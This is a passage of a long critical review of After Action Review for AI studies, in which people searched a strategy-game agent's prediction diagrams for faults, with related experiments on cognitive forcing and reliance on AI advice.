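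| Bug report: points to a flaw in the reasoning, or finds the diagram confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

(Only 50 written responses passed the researchers' filter, so some presumably contained more than one kind of statement.)

In their retrospective, Dodge and colleagues add that 10 of the 11 students with deep diagrams made at least one such statement, against 5 of the 11 with shallow ones, so the gap did not come from just one or two talkative students. Even so, if the diagrams had no effect, a difference at least as large as 10 against 5 would occur about 6 per cent of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

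A deep diagram also contains more to write about, which could explain much of the difference in observations, and more statements need not mean better understanding. The researchers quote one student's inference that the agent was thinking about how to win in the fewest rounds. Yet the agent received the same reward for a win however late it came, and it still looked only two rounds ahead. The student seems to have read too much into the diagram, as some did in the first study, but the researchers still counted the remark in favour of deep diagrams.

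The bug reports differed in content as well as number. In all four reports from the shallow group, students disagreed with the agent's strategy, and in three they complained that it had left minerals unspent near the end. This may not have been a fault, since the agent was about to win. If every purchase looked equally likely to succeed, it had no reason to prefer spending to saving. Some students with deep diagrams made the same complaint, but others found predictions that had turned out to be wrong.

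Few students explored the diagrams thoroughly. Screen recordings survived for 21 of the 22 students, and 10 of those 21 only panned and zoomed, five in each group. Many assessors will therefore see only what the software displays first. Among the more active students, five in the shallow group added a total of 155 further purchases to their diagrams. Five in the deep group added a total of 68 and also opened up 50 of the futures that followed from a purchase.

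Fifteen students also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. The median score for mental demand was 14.5 with shallow diagrams and 11 with deep ones, and for effort it was 15.5 and 13. Median frustration was higher with the deep diagrams, at 9 compared with 3. Perhaps the deep diagrams showed information that the other students had to work out themselves, but were more irritating to use. Students complained that they could not remember which shape stood for which fighter, and that related boxes were too far apart. Seven people's answers are missing and there was no significance test, so the scores are only weak evidence of a difference between the diagrams.

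### Checking the agent's predictions against events

The deep diagram's main advantage was that students could see when it was wrong. A shallow diagram might give a purchase a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that estimate could be sound even if the agent then lost, since it implies losing four times in ten. A deep diagram also shows the troops that the agent expects in each part of each lane a round later, so a student who has just watched that round can check whether those troops were there. Dodge and colleagues compare this to testing a scientific theory, which has to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

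Students in both studies made such checks. One in the first study noted that the agent had correctly predicted that the opponent would buy two more marines and a baneling. In the second, a student wrote that a prediction about marines was wrong, and later that another prediction was correct. A third student saw the agent strengthen the bottom lane against an attack that came from the top, and remarked that it "keeps assuming an attack on the bottom". This last observation is the most useful, because an assessor can learn from a repeated error when to be wary.

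These checks did not require much exploration. Of the three students whom Dodge and colleagues quote as finding such errors in the second study, two had only panned and zoomed. The future that the agent ranked highest was already on the screen, so they could find the errors by comparing it with the recording.

But a mismatch is not always a fault, because the diagram shows the opponent's purchases that the agent estimates would be most damaging, not necessarily the ones it considers most likely. When the opponent sent banelings along with the marines that the agent had prepared for, one student concluded that the opponent had outsmarted the agent. That would point to a fault if the combination did more harm than the agent's supposed worst case, but if it did less, the agent had merely been cautious. An unexpected purchase also leaves the rest of the prediction untested, because the agent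 was estimating what would follow from a different purchase.

Other errors are visible without any comparison, because they break the rules of the game. Lam and colleagues report that five of the people who built the agent and its software spent about four hours searching its diagrams for flaws. In one diagram, the opponent had two immortals but no building that could produce them. In another, the game continued after the agent's base had fallen, and the agent still had some chance of winning. The team also noticed base health rising in one diagram and wrote a script to look for this. The script found it in four of six lost games, each time just before the defeat.

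Lam and colleagues point out that such errors did not necessarily show in the agent's purchases. They also warn that a flaw can be very hard to find among thousands of possible futures, and suggest giving people a procedure to follow. But their own team knew the agent very well. Students with a few hours' experience of strategy games might not be able to find the same flaws, even with a good procedure.

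### The missing comparisons

Neither study measured whether the students' mental models were accurate. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the depth and breadth of those models but barely addressed how correct or useful they were. Accuracy can be measured. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of people reviewing tasks that an AI agent has finished, includes tests of how accurately they can identify the steps it took. In Tug of War, the researchers could have asked how many rounds ahead the agent looked, and the students who believed in a grand plan would probably have answered incorrectly.

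The first study also asked students repeatedly whether they would let the AI decide for them, but the published results do not tally their answers or compare them with how good the decisions were, so it is unclear whether the review helped anyone rely on the agent appropriately. Students asked for clarification much less often as the session went on. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have come to understand the diagrams or may have given up on them.

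Each study used a single recorded game, and both used the same agent. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, which describes the group's later software, states the belief that the benefits of the review probably do not depend on the domain, but the software works only with Tug of War.

The main limitation of both studies is that every student went through the review. Study Two compared one diagram with another, so it cannot show what the review's questions added to either. The students might have learned as much by watching the recording with the diagrams and no questions, or by playing the game for the same two hours. To find out, Khanna and colleagues later gave some people the agent's explanations without the review.

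## The controlled experiment: 65 people looking for an agent's faults

Khanna and colleagues tested whether people find more of an agent's faults with AAR/AI than with the agent's explanations alone. They had planned to do this in a laboratory, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped laboratory studies in March 2020. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* (Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team moved the work online. The team first asked 17 people to think aloud while using AAR/AI to look for faults in whatever way they liked. These participants were originally going to walk around a huge printed diagram on a conference table and mark it in pencil, but instead they marked up an online drawing from home. The researchers used the results to design the larger experiment, and built a website for it that combined the game, the diagram and the questions.

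The experiment included 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. Their median age was 24, about two thirds were students, and 49 were men. A coin flip put 33 people in the AAR/AI group and 32 in a comparison group. Everyone received a $20 gift card.

A researcher led each Zoom session, with two participants on average and never more than seven. The researchers could not control participants' screen sizes, connection quality or noise at home. They checked attention with questions during the tutorial, such as how many objects were on the left of the screen, and watched everyone's activity on a live dashboard. They discarded the data of one further person who would not stay on task. Conditions at home probably added random variation to both groups, which is more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one.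 Dikkala and colleagues admit they did not have high hopes for the results.

### What the two groups did

Every session began with a 30- to 40-minute tutorial. The researcher explained that one of the two players, the "Friendly AI", would lose the game, and that the task was to find "problems" in its actions. Participants saw a few examples, such as buying troops in both lanes at once, which the rules forbid. The researcher would not define "problem" further and told participants only, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

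Participants then watched a sped-up recording of the game, which paused before the decision under review. Everyone predicted which lane the agent would build in and what it would buy, watched the round, and answered at least one question about it. The agent's diagram appeared only after that. Participants clicked on any part of it that seemed wrong and described the problem. They did this at the eighth and fifteenth decision points, and could spend between 10 and 40 minutes on each.

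Both groups saw the same diagram, which showed five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered: the two it ranked best, one from the middle and the two it ranked worst. Bars beside each future divided the agent's estimate among the eight ways the game could end, in which one of the four bases either was destroyed or had the lowest health after 40 rounds.

The groups differed in the questions they answered and in how they could move around the diagram.

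| Part of the session | AAR/AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | Predict the agent's purchase | Predict the agent's purchase |
| After the round | What did the agent do, why, and what would you change? | What did the agent do? |
| Reporting a problem | Mark its place and say how certain you are; answer what, why and what changes | Mark its place and severity; describe it |
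| Labels | Could give each problem a label of their own | No labels |
| Moving around | Had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could not change a finished row | Could move freely between rows |

The comparison group therefore had considerable structure too. Its members heard the rules and the agent's objective, made a prediction before each decision, and wrote down what happened, which covers much of the first four steps of AAR/AI. Their prediction differed slightly from the one in the seven-step procedure, because it was about what the agent *would* do, not what it *should* do. The steps unique to the AAR/AI group were asking why and asking what to change. That group also had the labels and the rule about finishing rows, neither of which is among the seven steps. The researchers had noticed in earlier trials that AAR/AI seemed to make people search more consistently,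 and they added the labels to encourage this further. In describing the sessions, they don't mention an overall review of lessons at the end, which would have been step 7.

### Ten faults, nine of them exaggerated

Each of the two decision points contained five faults. The researchers found them by writing scripts that searched the agent's diagrams for predictions that had to be wrong, such as ones that broke the rules of the game, and then checking the results by hand. Five of the ten faults were in the component that predicts the next state of the game, and the other five were in the component that estimates the chance of winning.

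In one of the prediction faults, the diagram showed two immortals side by side in the bottom lane. The opponent could have at most one by the next round, because it had only just bought its first building for producing them and each building produces one fighter a round.

A fault in the other component appeared when the agent compared two very similar purchases of marines. It estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent with one additional marine building, but at 0.1 per cent with two, where it also predicted that it would lose its bottom base. One more building could not plausibly reduce the chance of winning that much.

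The agent had made errors at all ten places, but people in pilot sessions rarely noticed them, so the researchers altered nine of the ten to make them easier to see. They put the immortals in two neighbouring squares of the map, and in another diagram they raised the number of marines in a lane to 21, although the agent had only four buildings there to produce them. For the two marine purchases, they changed a predicted win into a predicted loss, which goes further than exaggerating an error.

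The researchers left one fault unchanged. Each player did the same thing in the top lane across three possible futures, so the troops there should have been the same, but one future had one fewer marine.

The published list seems to swap the types of two faults. It classes an immortal that appears without a building to produce it as a fault about the chance of winning, and a predicted victory after the agent's own base has fallen as a fault about the next state. If the analysis used the same labels, its comparison of the two types is slightly off, though the overall totals would not change.

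### How the researchers scored a report

For each fault, a participant could earn one point for marking the right place in the diagram and another for describing what was wrong there, with half a point for a partly correct description. Two researchers independently scored the same fifth of the data, reached 80.6 per cent agreement, and then divided the rest between them.

Participants often reported the same fault more than once, and a single report could cover several faults, so the usual formulas for recall and precision did not fit. Khanna and colleagues worked out their own. For each fault, they took the best mark for location and the best mark for description that a person earned in any report. Repeating a discovery therefore earned nothing extra. They added up these points and divided the total in two ways:

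- Recall = points ÷ (2 × number of known faults)
- Precision = points ÷ (2 × number of reports)

With ten known faults, recall is the number of points out of 20.

The paper's worked example has three people and three faults, A, B and C, so there are six points to earn. Alice submits three reports, in which she locates and describes both B and C. Bob submits two, one of which describes A without locating it. Cindy submits four. She locates A, and both locates and describes B.

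| Person | Reports | Points | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 1/6 = 17% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Cindy | 4 | 3 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/8 = 38% |

Precision has an unusual meaning here, as Cindy's result shows. All four of her reports locate a real fault, so on the ordinary definition her precision would be 100 per cent. The formula gives 38 per cent because one of her reports earns all three points and the others only repeat parts of it. Repetition lowers precision just as a false alarm does, and so does reporting a genuine flaw that isn't on the researchers' list. Low precision therefore does not mean that most of what people reported was wrong.

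### The AAR/AI group found more

The table gives the average for each group. The last column shows how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if AAR/AI had no effect.

| Measure | AAR/AI group | Comparison group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, next-state faults | 0.258 | 0.086 | < 0.001 |
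| Recall, chance-of-winning faults | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.0035 |
| Precision, all ten faults | 0.179 | 0.116 | 0.046 |
| Precision, next-state faults | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.12 |
| Precision, chance-of-winning faults | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.24 |

A recall of 0.233 is equivalent to finding about 2.3 of the ten faults, and a recall of 0.080 to about 0.8. Someone could also score about 2.3 by locating four or five faults without describing any of them. The difference in recall is large when measured in standard deviations (*d* = 1.12). The AAR/AI group did better on every one of the ten faults. Some people in that group found the one fault that the researchers had left unaltered, but nobody in the comparison group did.

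The gain in precision is smaller (*d* = 0.51) and much less certain. It is barely significant at the 5 per cent level, and the difference is not significant for either type of fault alone. The gain still helps to rule out the possibility that the AAR/AI group raised its recall just by reporting everything as a fault. This was a concern because its members submitted so many reports. Even the member with the fewest, nine, submitted more reports than three quarters of the comparison group.

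Khanna and colleagues also say that people using AAR/AI were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but this is an odds ratio of 5.9, which is easy to misread. The odds of finding a fault are the number of people who find it divided by the number who don't. If 10 per cent of one group find a fault, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. An odds ratio of 5.9 raises the odds to about 0.66, which means that about 40 per cent of the other group find it, or four times the share. The AAR/AI group's average recall was about 2.9 times the comparison group's, which is the better figure to remember.

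*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, a December 2021 news story from Oregon State University, reports that people using the review found far more bugs "with greater consistency". Whether they were more consistent depends on the measure. Recall varied more from person to person in the AAR/AI group, with a standard deviation of 0.160 compared with 0.105. Relative to each group's average, it varied less in the AAR/AI group, because many people in the comparison group must have scored at or near zero.

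The effect on recall is larger than the average of 0.67 for debriefs of human performance, but those studies measured how well people performed after a debrief, whereas Khanna and colleagues counted the faults that participants reported *during* the review. Participants did not then examine a new decision without the questions, so it is unclear whether they understood the agent better by the end or the questions helped only while they were on the screen.

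### Naming the faults

Members of the AAR/AI group could label each problem however they liked, and the researchers sorted the labels into eight categories. More than 120 labels used concepts from the game, such as "nexus health" (a nexus is a base), and a similar number used AI concepts, such as "bad prediction". More than 80 just numbered the problems. Some labels gave only a position in the diagram, and a few described the participant's mood ("bored").

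People with higher total scores tended to use labels about AI (a correlation of *r* = 0.54), counting or arithmetic (0.50) and the game (0.46). The other categories had small negative correlations with scores. One participant who scored 14 out of 20 used the label "winning percentage".

The reports behind these labels show some of the ways people found faults. Some checked the numbers. Under the label "number", one wrote that "the total marines are 9 but it only shows 6". Another worked through a predicted battle in which the agent lost three marines and a baneling while its opponent lost only a baneling, and concluded that the figures did not add up. Others used the rules of the game, including a participant who noticed that a badly damaged base had returned to full health. One participant's clicks show that they looked at each prediction on one level of the diagram of possible futures,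 went deeper when something seemed wrong, and then returned to the same level.

Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may help people to see a pattern behind separate errors. The correlations can't establish this, since they come only from people who had the labels, and seeing the pattern could easily be what leads people to write informative labels. Someone may write "battlefield counting issues" rather than "problem2" because they have already noticed that the marines don't add up. According to a caption in the article, the correlation is also between people's scores in each category and their total scores. If so, part of it is automatic, because the points in each category count towards the total.

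The labels also complicate the count of reports. Participants used labels such as "no problem" 70 times to record that they had looked at something and found nothing wrong. The 33 people submitted about 435 reports, so if each of these labels belonged to a separate report, roughly one report in six did not claim a problem. The AAR/AI group would still have reported many more problems than the comparison group. Its precision might be higher than the published figure, because the formula divides by all reports, including those that claimed no problem.

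### Workload and time

The researchers expected AAR/AI to make the task feel harder, because people in their earlier experiment with a simpler game had found the most effective explanations more demanding. They again measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, leaving out its question about physical effort. None of the other five ratings differed significantly between the groups, with *p* values from 0.13 to 0.88.

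The review may still require extra effort. Fourteen of the 65 participants, eight in the AAR/AI group and six in the comparison group, did not complete the questionnaire. With only 51 people left, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. The missing answers may also have skewed the result if the people who found the session most tiring skipped this last form.

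The AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decision points (*p* = 0.025 and 0.013), but its members did not report significantly more time pressure. Khanna and colleagues do not give the difference in minutes. They leave open whether any extra effort was usefully spent examining the agent more closely or wasted on operating the review.

### What made the difference

Something in the AAR/AI group's sessions almost certainly helped its members find more faults. The coin flip makes it unlikely that one group had better players, and chance is a poor explanation for such a large gap in recall. It is much harder to say what helped, because the two groups' sessions differed in several ways, although Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI was the only difference.

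The idea behind the review is that people who explain why an agent acted as it did will notice when its reasoning makes no sense. A simpler explanation is that people who must finish one row before starting another are less likely to skip part of the diagram. A checklist could achieve this without any questions about the agent's reasons. The extra time could have had a similar effect. If the review makes people willing to look for longer, that is an advantage, but telling them to spend half an hour on each decision might produce the same result more simply.

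Part of the gain came from the number of reports alone. The AAR/AI group submitted 2.1 times as many as the comparison group. If those reports had been just as productive as the comparison group's, they would have raised the average from 0.8 faults to about 1.7. The actual average was 2.3, so more than half of the gain could come from greater volume and the rest from better reports. (This is only a rough division, since further reports normally bring fewer new discoveries.)

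The scoring may also have favoured the AAR/AI group. Its members answered three questions about each problem, while the comparison group wrote one description. Someone who locates a suspicious row of marines and is then asked why it is wrong and what to change has more chances to earn the point for description. Khanna and colleagues do not report the points for location and description separately. They also do not say that the scorers were unaware of which group each report came from, and the scorers could probably have told from the three answers.

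These points give little reason to doubt that the whole package works better for this task, but they do mean that a designer who copies only the questions, or only the labels, can't count on the same result. Another group that worked through the diagram row by row for the same length of time, but without the extra questions, would have helped separate the explanations.

The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the prediction that people make before each decision, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. In their retrospective, they describe this prediction as a key part of their strategy for keeping assessors active, because it makes them second-guess the agent instead of going along with whatever it does. Both groups made predictions, so this can't explain the difference between them, but it may have helped both.

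### Exaggerated faults, short sessions and a trimmed diagram

Khanna and colleagues defend exaggerating the faults by arguing that the natural ones were too subtle. If almost nobody can find a fault using either method, an experiment will show no difference between them, even if one is better. They add that both groups saw the same alterations. They had also exaggerated some kinds of fault by different amounts, and found no sign that the amount mattered.

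This is a good defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show how much AAR/AI would help with faults an agent produces on its own. The review may have made people look at each row, where an altered prediction was fairly easy to see. With a natural fault, they might look at the right row and still miss it. The results for unaltered faults are encouraging but come from a single fault.

Neither group averaged as much as 25 per cent on either measure. The researchers blame limited time, since participants could not give them more than two hours. Both groups had the same limit, but it may have affected the AAR/AI group more. Some of its members used labels to record that they had run out of time, while the comparison group chose to finish sooner. Longer sessions might have widened the gap.

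The diagram was also much smaller than the agent's full set of predictions. The researchers selected a part that contained everything relevant to the ten faults, and participants could zoom in or hide things but could not open further futures. Khanna and colleagues explain that people who explore freely all see something different, which would make the results vary too much for a statistical comparison. Outside the laboratory, an assessor would first have to find the right part of the diagram. Working through every row is much less practical when the agent has considered thousands of futures than when someone has already chosen the rows.

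Participants also knew more than an assessor usually would. They knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. Pat, the test pilot, would not know in advance whether anything was wrong with a landing. Both decisions that participants examined contained five problems, so the experiment can't show whether AAR/AI makes people more likely to find fault with sound reasoning.

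Leaving "problem" undefined may also have lowered the scores, because participants had to find ten listed errors without being told what kind of error counted. The researchers wanted participants to apply their own standards, as programmers must when no one is there to confirm that a suspicious line of code is wrong. But they scored the reports against a fixed list of objective errors. A participant who made a sensible objection to the agent's strategy got no credit for it, even though the definition of a failure that Khanna and colleagues adopt depends on the user's standards.

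### Later studies that use AAR/AI

When the university published its story at the end of 2021, the researchers were looking for partners to help validate the approach further. Since then, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, in which some people used AAR/AI and others examined the same agent without it. The central result is still based on 65 people, one agent and two decisions.

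The team later adapted AAR/AI so that participants reviewed whole games instead of single decisions. Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, summarises the experiment and describes a study in which ten people used the adapted review to rank six versions of an agent that plays relatives of noughts and crosses. The researchers had deliberately altered the agent so that the versions differed in quality. Participants ranked them well overall, but all ten used the review, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

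Other researchers have used AAR/AI as a tool without testing it. *How Far Are We?* (2023), a study of students learning software engineering with ChatGPT, adapted the steps so that all students would assess the chatbot's faults in the same way. It cites Khanna and colleagues as evidence that the method works. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) asked both of its groups the AAR/AI questions. This keeps the questions from affecting the comparison, but it also means the study can't show whether the questions help.

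*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) returns to the Army's idea of reviewing a team. It describes a web tool for a person who has just completed a task with an AI agent. The tool plays side-by-side recordings of what each saw, next to a timeline and a chat window where a language model answers questions. In one example, a person notices that the agent kept chopping wood after the two already had enough to build their house, and asks what stage of its program the agent was in at the time. This person starts with their own question, whereas participants in the 65-person experiment answered the same questions for every problem they reported.

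## Which parts of the review do the work

The people who used AAR/AI in the 65-person experiment had extra questions, labels, a set route through the diagram and more time, and any of these could have helped them find faults. Both groups also predicted the agent's purchase beforehand, which may have helped everyone. Several other experiments have tested one of these elements or something similar. People studied an agent over a series of decisions in only one of these experiments. In most of the others, they took an AI's advice on a task of their own.

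### Predicting the agent's next move

The Oregon State group's earlier experiment with a simpler game, 4-Towers, relied heavily on prediction. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course. In the game, the agent controls a tank at the center of a map divided into four quadrants, and at each decision point it must attack something in one of them. It earns points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying a target, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health, so attacking a large fort may earn more points now but shorten the tank's life.

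Each student worked through the same 14 decisions. They looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. The researchers made these by altering one object at a time, such as by turning an enemy into a friend, and measuring how much the estimates changed. Another group saw reward bars, which divided the agent's expected score into six types, such as points for damaging enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

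At the end, the students described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and deducted a few for misconceptions.

Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005), by about 23 points as inferred from the published variances. Students who saw only one explanation did not score significantly higher than those who saw neither. But when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, with everyone who did not, the reward bars made a significant difference (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086).

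The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which often predicted a loss of points for hurting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. This was left over from its training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight students showed that they understood this, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

Explanations helped the students' predictions much less. A random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. At least 75 per cent of the students without explanations predicted correctly at decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13. No group did better than guessing at decisions 4, 7, 10 and 12. Reward bars helped at the three decisions that involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, and none of the six types of reward was for destroying one. However, students with both explanations did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11, where those without any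 did best. At decision 6, one student without explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A student with both tried to combine the tank's own health, the enemies' health and which objects were friends, and chose the wrong target.

No group showed evidence of improving over the 14 decisions, but some students may still have learned. Everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so the effect of learning can't be separated from differences in difficulty. Three of the four easiest decisions were among the first five. A student who was steadily learning could still get decision 3 right and decision 12 wrong, so the average could stay flat or even fall.

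Comparing the groups removes part of this problem, since they all faced the same decisions. If explanations helped people learn, the groups that saw them should have pulled further ahead of the group that did not. They did not show this trend. The students with both explanations did best at decisions 10 and 12, but worst at 9 and 11. Still, all four groups might have learned at the same rate just by watching the agent. With about 31 people per group, the standard error for one group at one decision was as much as 9 percentage points, so a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. Researchers could check for shared learning by giving some people decision 12 at the start and comparing them with people who reach it after 11 others.

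It is also plausible that people really learned little. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, even after seeing how each patient fared. The physicians had no information about whether the AI had been tested and may have assumed it made no errors. People doing AAR/AI at least know they should look for errors.

Prediction changed what the 4-Towers students thought about. Many of those with reward bars predicted the agent's move by imagining its next explanation, for instance by working out which target would have the tallest bars. It is unclear whether this made them more accurate. Students who saw only reward bars referred to the map significantly less often than the other groups did. Since every student made predictions, the experiment can't show what prediction adds to a review, but it suggests that predicting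 14 decisions and seeing the answers is not enough to make people good at predicting an agent.

### Committing to an answer first

A prediction also commits the assessor to an answer before the agent acts. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of commitment as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements and make people think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and this experiment introduced it to research on AI advice.

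The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals online. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained why. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended removing something else.

Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another condition had no AI. Each person tried two of these conditions. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

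| | Recommendation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All meals: person chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not improve overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others, so they may also have rejected a little more good advice. The results for complete swaps were weaker. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 3 to 9 per cent, but the drop in overreliance, from 30 to 26 per cent, was not significant.

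The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer was what helped. A 30-second delay may work just as well. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own answer while they wait, in which case the delay would be a milder way of getting them to commit to one.

People who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", seem to have gained more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. A test pilot who finds the questions tedious may get less out of AAR/AI than one who enjoys them.

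Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies in which people received only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on incorrect suggestions, which suggests that people can be pushed to think without having to commit to an answer first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

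Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer by 0.58, so someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 37 per cent of the time with one more point of confidence. This held after adjusting for whether the person or the AI was right. The analysis was small and the researchers had not planned it in advance, and people who are already confident may differ from people whom a procedure makes confident. But in a review, the same tendency would produce false alarms. If Pat, the test pilot, has firmly said that the airplane should circle round, Pat may treat a good landing as a fault.

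### Explaining the agent to oneself

Education researchers call it "self-explanation" when learners work out for themselves why something is so. Khanna and colleagues cite evidence that this helps people acquire knowledge, whether or not someone prompts them to do it. They also cite a study by Chi and colleagues in which learners who relied more heavily on worked examples did worse, apparently because they could not explain the examples to themselves. The "why" questions in AAR/AI are prompts for self-explanation.

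Self-explanation may work less well for understanding an agent than for solving a physics problem. A student who explains why a ball falls can check the explanation against the laws in a textbook. The students who thought the StarCraft agent had a plan for the whole game had no such reference, and a why-question can help someone develop a wrong idea like theirs as well as a right one. In 4-Towers, everyone had to write down why they expected each move, so there was no comparison group without self-explanation.

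*First Impressions* (2026) cites a more direct test by Li and colleagues, in which people used an AI to predict diabetes. Explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people's decisions more accurate. This is encouraging for AAR/AI, which also combines an explanation with questions about it, but Li and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions, not their understanding of the AI.

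In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question that resemble those in AAR/AI. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. They rated how ready each draft was, answered any questions about the plan, then rated the draft again and gave feedback. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, which is close to asking why the AI chose that step. Another considered how the result would differ if a key step changed, which is somewhat like the AAR/AI question about what the assessor would change. A third group did both, and a fourth had no questions.

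People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant (*p* = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Answering both sets of questions did not produce a significant improvement either.

The results for accuracy, which also counted whether people recognised sound drafts, are contradictory. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the group with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions work best, but their results do not establish that these questions are better than none.

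The participants themselves thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is a reason for caution about the first AAR/AI study, where students said the review had helped them. The experiment is also only a partial test of self-explanation. Participants chose from a list of assumptions that the same AI model had written, with one decoy among them, while assessors in AAR/AI have to produce their own explanations. Still, the experiment suggests that a designer should not treat the review's questions as interchangeable or assume that three are better than one.

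### Searching in a fixed order and for longer

People had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. This rule may simply have kept them from skipping parts of the diagram, which would help more with obvious faults than with subtle ones.

None of the experiments on forcing varied the order in which people searched. The closest parallel is the medical checklist. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which checklists and similar devices, used at the moment of decision, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. This supports building a procedure into the task. However, a checklist usually specifies what to consider as well as when, whereas the AAR/AI rule only made people finish each row.

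A set route could also affect how carefully people check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 participants, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. In this account, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make checking easy enough. A set route could make checking easier, because the assessor doesn't have to decide where to look next or remember which rows are done. But it could also make more work for a skilled assessor, who would have to go through rows that are obviously fine.

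People had a lot to search in 4-Towers, where the full display had 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. Students who saw both explanations felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of the two explanations would predict (*p* = 0.015), and some complained that they couldn't tell which information mattered. A set order might have helped them, but it might also have made them spend time on maps they didn't need.

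They also spent longer on the decisions than the other groups without predicting them any better overall. But they had more to read, so this is little evidence about whether extra time would help people who all see the same material. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is a cleaner test of time, but it came before people saw the AI's recommendation and may have helped them form an independent view. The AAR/AI group spent at least some of its extra time looking at the agent's diagram and writing about it, which gave them more chances to notice an impossible number of marines.

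### An experiment with eight groups

A single experiment could separate the effects of the why-questions, the fixed order and the labels by giving each possible combination of them to a different group. Each part would be either present or absent, which makes eight groups. The participants, agent and diagram could be like those in the 65-person experiment.

Everyone would spend exactly 25 minutes on each decision. Writing answers would use up some of this time, so the why-questions would have to improve understanding more than the searching they replaced. Everyone would also predict the agent's purchase first; testing prediction as a fourth ingredient would take 16 groups. No group would be asked what to change, since that question may not have the same effect as asking why.

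Scoring would also need to be the same for everyone. Each participant would mark where a problem is and describe it in a single box. Answers to the why-questions would go in a separate box, and the scorers would see neither these answers nor the labels, so nobody would earn extra points just for having more places to write.

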